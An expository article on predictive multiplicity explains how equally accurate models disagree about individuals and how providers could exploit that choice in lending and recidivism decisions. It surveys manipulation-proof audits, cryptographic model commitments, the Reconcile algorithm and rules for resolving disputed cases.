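Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 8,000 would repay. It has 16 models, all of which refuse the 2,000 who would not repay. Each model also wrongly refuses 500 applicants who would repay, and no two models wrongly refuse the same applicant. Every model therefore has a 5% error rate, and any two disagree about 1,000 applicants, or 10%.

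Each of the 16 models wrongly refuses 500 different creditworthy applicants, so each of the 8,000 creditworthy applicants is refused by exactly one model. A lender that wants to turn down a creditworthy former employee can use the model that refuses that person for all applicants, and its error rate will still be 5%. If another model's 500 wrongful refusals are all in one district, the lender can use that model to avoid lending there.

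If the lender can choose the model after seeing a random applicant, rather than before, the chance of a wrong decision can rise from 5% to 80%. The order of events matters in the same way when an adversary picks a route for each request.

### Seventy-eight models of reoffending

Real models often make the same mistakes, which leaves the provider less choice. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019. The models predicted who would return to prison for a new offence within five years.

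Ten runs of a search produced 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between demographic groups. On average, two of the models gave the same prediction for 91% of people. Nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78 models, and for the rest the prediction depended on which model was used.

Singh and Castillo also derive the maximum possible disagreement. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree, and the average number of disagreeing pairs per person is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models that each err on 35% of cases, roughly the error rate of their basic scoring models, a random pair could disagree on up to 46% of cases. The observed disagreement was 9%, and most of the disputed cases were close to the cutoff between the two predictions.

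Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced disagreement. All the models had to have small gaps between groups, and none could raise a person's risk score because the person had made progress in rehabilitation. The search also looked for fair models rather than for models that disagree. A provider with a particular person in mind might therefore be able to change the predictions for more than 30% of people.

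Models with different predictions can still lead to the same decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. Over 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under each model, but showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score led to automatic rejection. The choice of model would matter more if decisions were based on the score alone.

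### Choosing a model to obtain a decision

Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, reported that a provider can deliberately choose among equally accurate models to get the decision it wants about an individual. They found this on standard datasets about credit, income and rearrest. Requiring the models to match on several performance measures instead of one reduced the problem but did not remove it.

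A tighter risk certificate would not solve this, because changing the prediction for one person among 1,000 test cases changes the measured error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the sampling error. A solution has to limit what the provider can change or when it can choose a predictor.

### An audit that covers every consistent model

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider an auditor who knows the class of models a provider uses and asks for the current model's decisions on selected cases. After the audit, the provider may switch to any model in the class that would have made the same decisions on those cases.

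The audit estimates a property μ, here the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. An estimate μ̂ is *manipulation-proof* to within t if

|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ t for every model h in the class that agrees with the audited answers

An estimate from a random sample may become wrong if the provider switches models after the audit. Suppose every model in the class refuses everyone in one group, but the class allows any combination of decisions for the 200 people in the other. The auditor checks the model's decisions for a random 100 of those 200 and finds 30 approvals. The estimated difference in approval rates is 30 percentage points, which may be accurate on the day of the audit. But the provider could then switch to a model that makes the same decisions for those 100 people and different ones for the other 100. Depending on how many of the other 100 it approves, the true difference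 could be anything from 15 to 65 points.

Yan and Zhang's method chooses its questions to narrow that range:

1. Find all models in the class that agree with the answers so far.
2. Compute the highest and lowest values of μ among them. If they differ by at most 2t, stop and report the midpoint.
3. Otherwise, ask about the case that leaves the fewest further questions in the worst case, and return to step 1.

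The method works well when the class is simple. Suppose that 100 people in a group have different credit scores and every model in the class approves those above some cutoff. If the model approves the person ranked 60th from the bottom and refuses the one ranked 50th, only its decisions on the nine people between them are unknown, so the approval rate must be between 41% and 50%.

No deterministic method needs fewer questions in the worst case, but finding the best question can take too much computation. Yan and Zhang therefore also give a faster randomised version that needs somewhat more questions.

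If the class allows any combination of decisions, the guarantee requires far more answers than an ordinary estimate. For a group of 100,000 people, 600 random answers are enough to estimate the approval rate to within five percentage points, with 90% confidence. A manipulation-proof estimate of the same precision requires answers for 90,000 of them, because the provider could change every decision the auditor did not check.

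The guarantee covers only a difference between groups, so in the example with a cutoff, the provider can still choose what happens to any of the nine people in the middle. The guarantee fails if the provider uses a model outside the assumed class or gives the auditor different answers than it would give customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) addresses providers that tailor their answers to the audit, and *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends manipulation-proof audits to several groups.

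### Committing to a model or a search plan

A provider can also bind itself to one model by publishing a code computed from the model's weights. This *cryptographic commitment* keeps the weights secret but prevents the provider from changing them later. *FairProof* (2024) combines it with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the provider prove a statement about the model without revealing the model. Customers can then check that the provider uses the same model for everyone. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extends the commitment to the training data, so the provider can also prove how it trained the model.

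Committing to a model prevents the lender in the example from switching later, but it could still commit to the model that refuses its former employee. To prevent this, it would have to commit before it knows who will apply, or commit to a search plan that specifies the data, the types of model and the rule for choosing among the results. If the plan leaves a choice open, the lender can make it later with an applicant in mind.

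Chou and colleagues recommend registering the search plan in advance for one-off analyses, such as forensic evidence in a trial. They recommend keeping dated versions of systems that change often, so a court or regulator can judge a disputed decision using the model that made it. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and found no field whose rules require a search plan in advance.

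### The Reconcile algorithm

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use disagreement between two models to improve them. Their algorithm, Reconcile, takes two models that estimate probabilities, a gap g and a share s. It repeats these steps until the models differ by more than g for less than a share s of people:

1. Find everyone for whom the estimates differ by more than g. Separate those for whom the first model's estimate is higher from those for whom the second's is higher.
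2. In each of these two groups, compare each model's average estimate with the actual rate of the outcome.
3. Choose the group and model for which the group's share of the population times the squared error of the average is largest. Shift that model's estimates for the whole group by the size of the error.

Within each group, the models' average estimates differ by more than g, so at least one of them is off by more than g/2. Suppose that for 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, model A predicts a 30% risk of default, model B predicts 60%, and 55% default. Reconcile raises A's estimates for this group by 25 percentage points. A's mean squared error over all applicants falls by the group's share times the square of the shift, 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.00625. The models now differ by five points in this group.

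Each round lowers one model's mean squared error by at least sg²/16. This error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. Neither model finishes less accurate than it started. If both models start with a mean squared error of 0.2, with g = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the process takes at most 12,800 rounds.

These results assume that the true rates are known. Reconcile estimates them from cases that neither model has used, and a union bound covers all the pairs of models it could produce. The number of cases needed does not depend on how complex the models are. Roth and colleagues call this number "remarkably small", but the constants in their theorem are large, and it requires roughly 200 million cases to guarantee with 90% confidence that the final models differ by more than ten percentage points for fewer than 10% of people.

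Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, developed a practical version for many models, which first corrects the pairs that disagree most. In their experiments, it often reduced disagreement to nearly zero while keeping accuracy competitive, but they did not prove a comparable guarantee.

#### When a provider picks one of the models

The theorem holds for any two starting models, including one that a provider picked strategically. But it covers groups and averages, while the provider may care about only one person. Two models that differ for less than a share s of people already count as agreeing, so Reconcile makes no changes. Even a small remaining gap can matter, since estimates of 49% and 51% lead to opposite decisions if the cutoff is 50%. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and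 colleagues that also aims to make the models' decisions agree.

Chou and colleagues tested Reconcile on four datasets, pairing an ordinary model with one picked to reverse its decision about a particular person. After Reconcile ran, both models gave the reversed decision in 6.5% to 41.9% of cases, depending on the dataset, and they still gave opposite decisions in another 7.7% to 71.1%. Both gave the reversed decision 2.1 to 6.7 times as often as when the second model was chosen at random. Part of that difference arises because many of the random models already agreed with the ordinary one about the person.

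### Deciding the disputed cases

Roth and colleagues suggest that when the models still disagree about a person, a panel of experts can review the case or the provider can use the estimate most favourable to that person. Both options are practical only if there are few such people.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons. They propose measuring how much similarly accurate models disagree about each person and reporting the result to the organisations that use the system. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use a related measure to send unstable predictions to human reviewers. They warn that models can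 agree and all be wrong, so reviewing only disputed cases will miss some errors.

Singh and Castillo tested the favourable rule by giving each person the lowest risk score from any of their 78 models. The rule wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with an average of 43.0% for their basic scoring models. But it missed 31.1% of those who reoffended, compared with 17.0% for the basic models.

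The favourable rule picks a model separately for each person, so it is a new policy and needs its own certificate. It protects people only if the provider commits to the whole pool of models in advance, because otherwise the provider could choose which models to include. In the loan example, the former employee would get a loan if the lender applied the rule to all 16 models, but not if it kept only the one under which they are refused.
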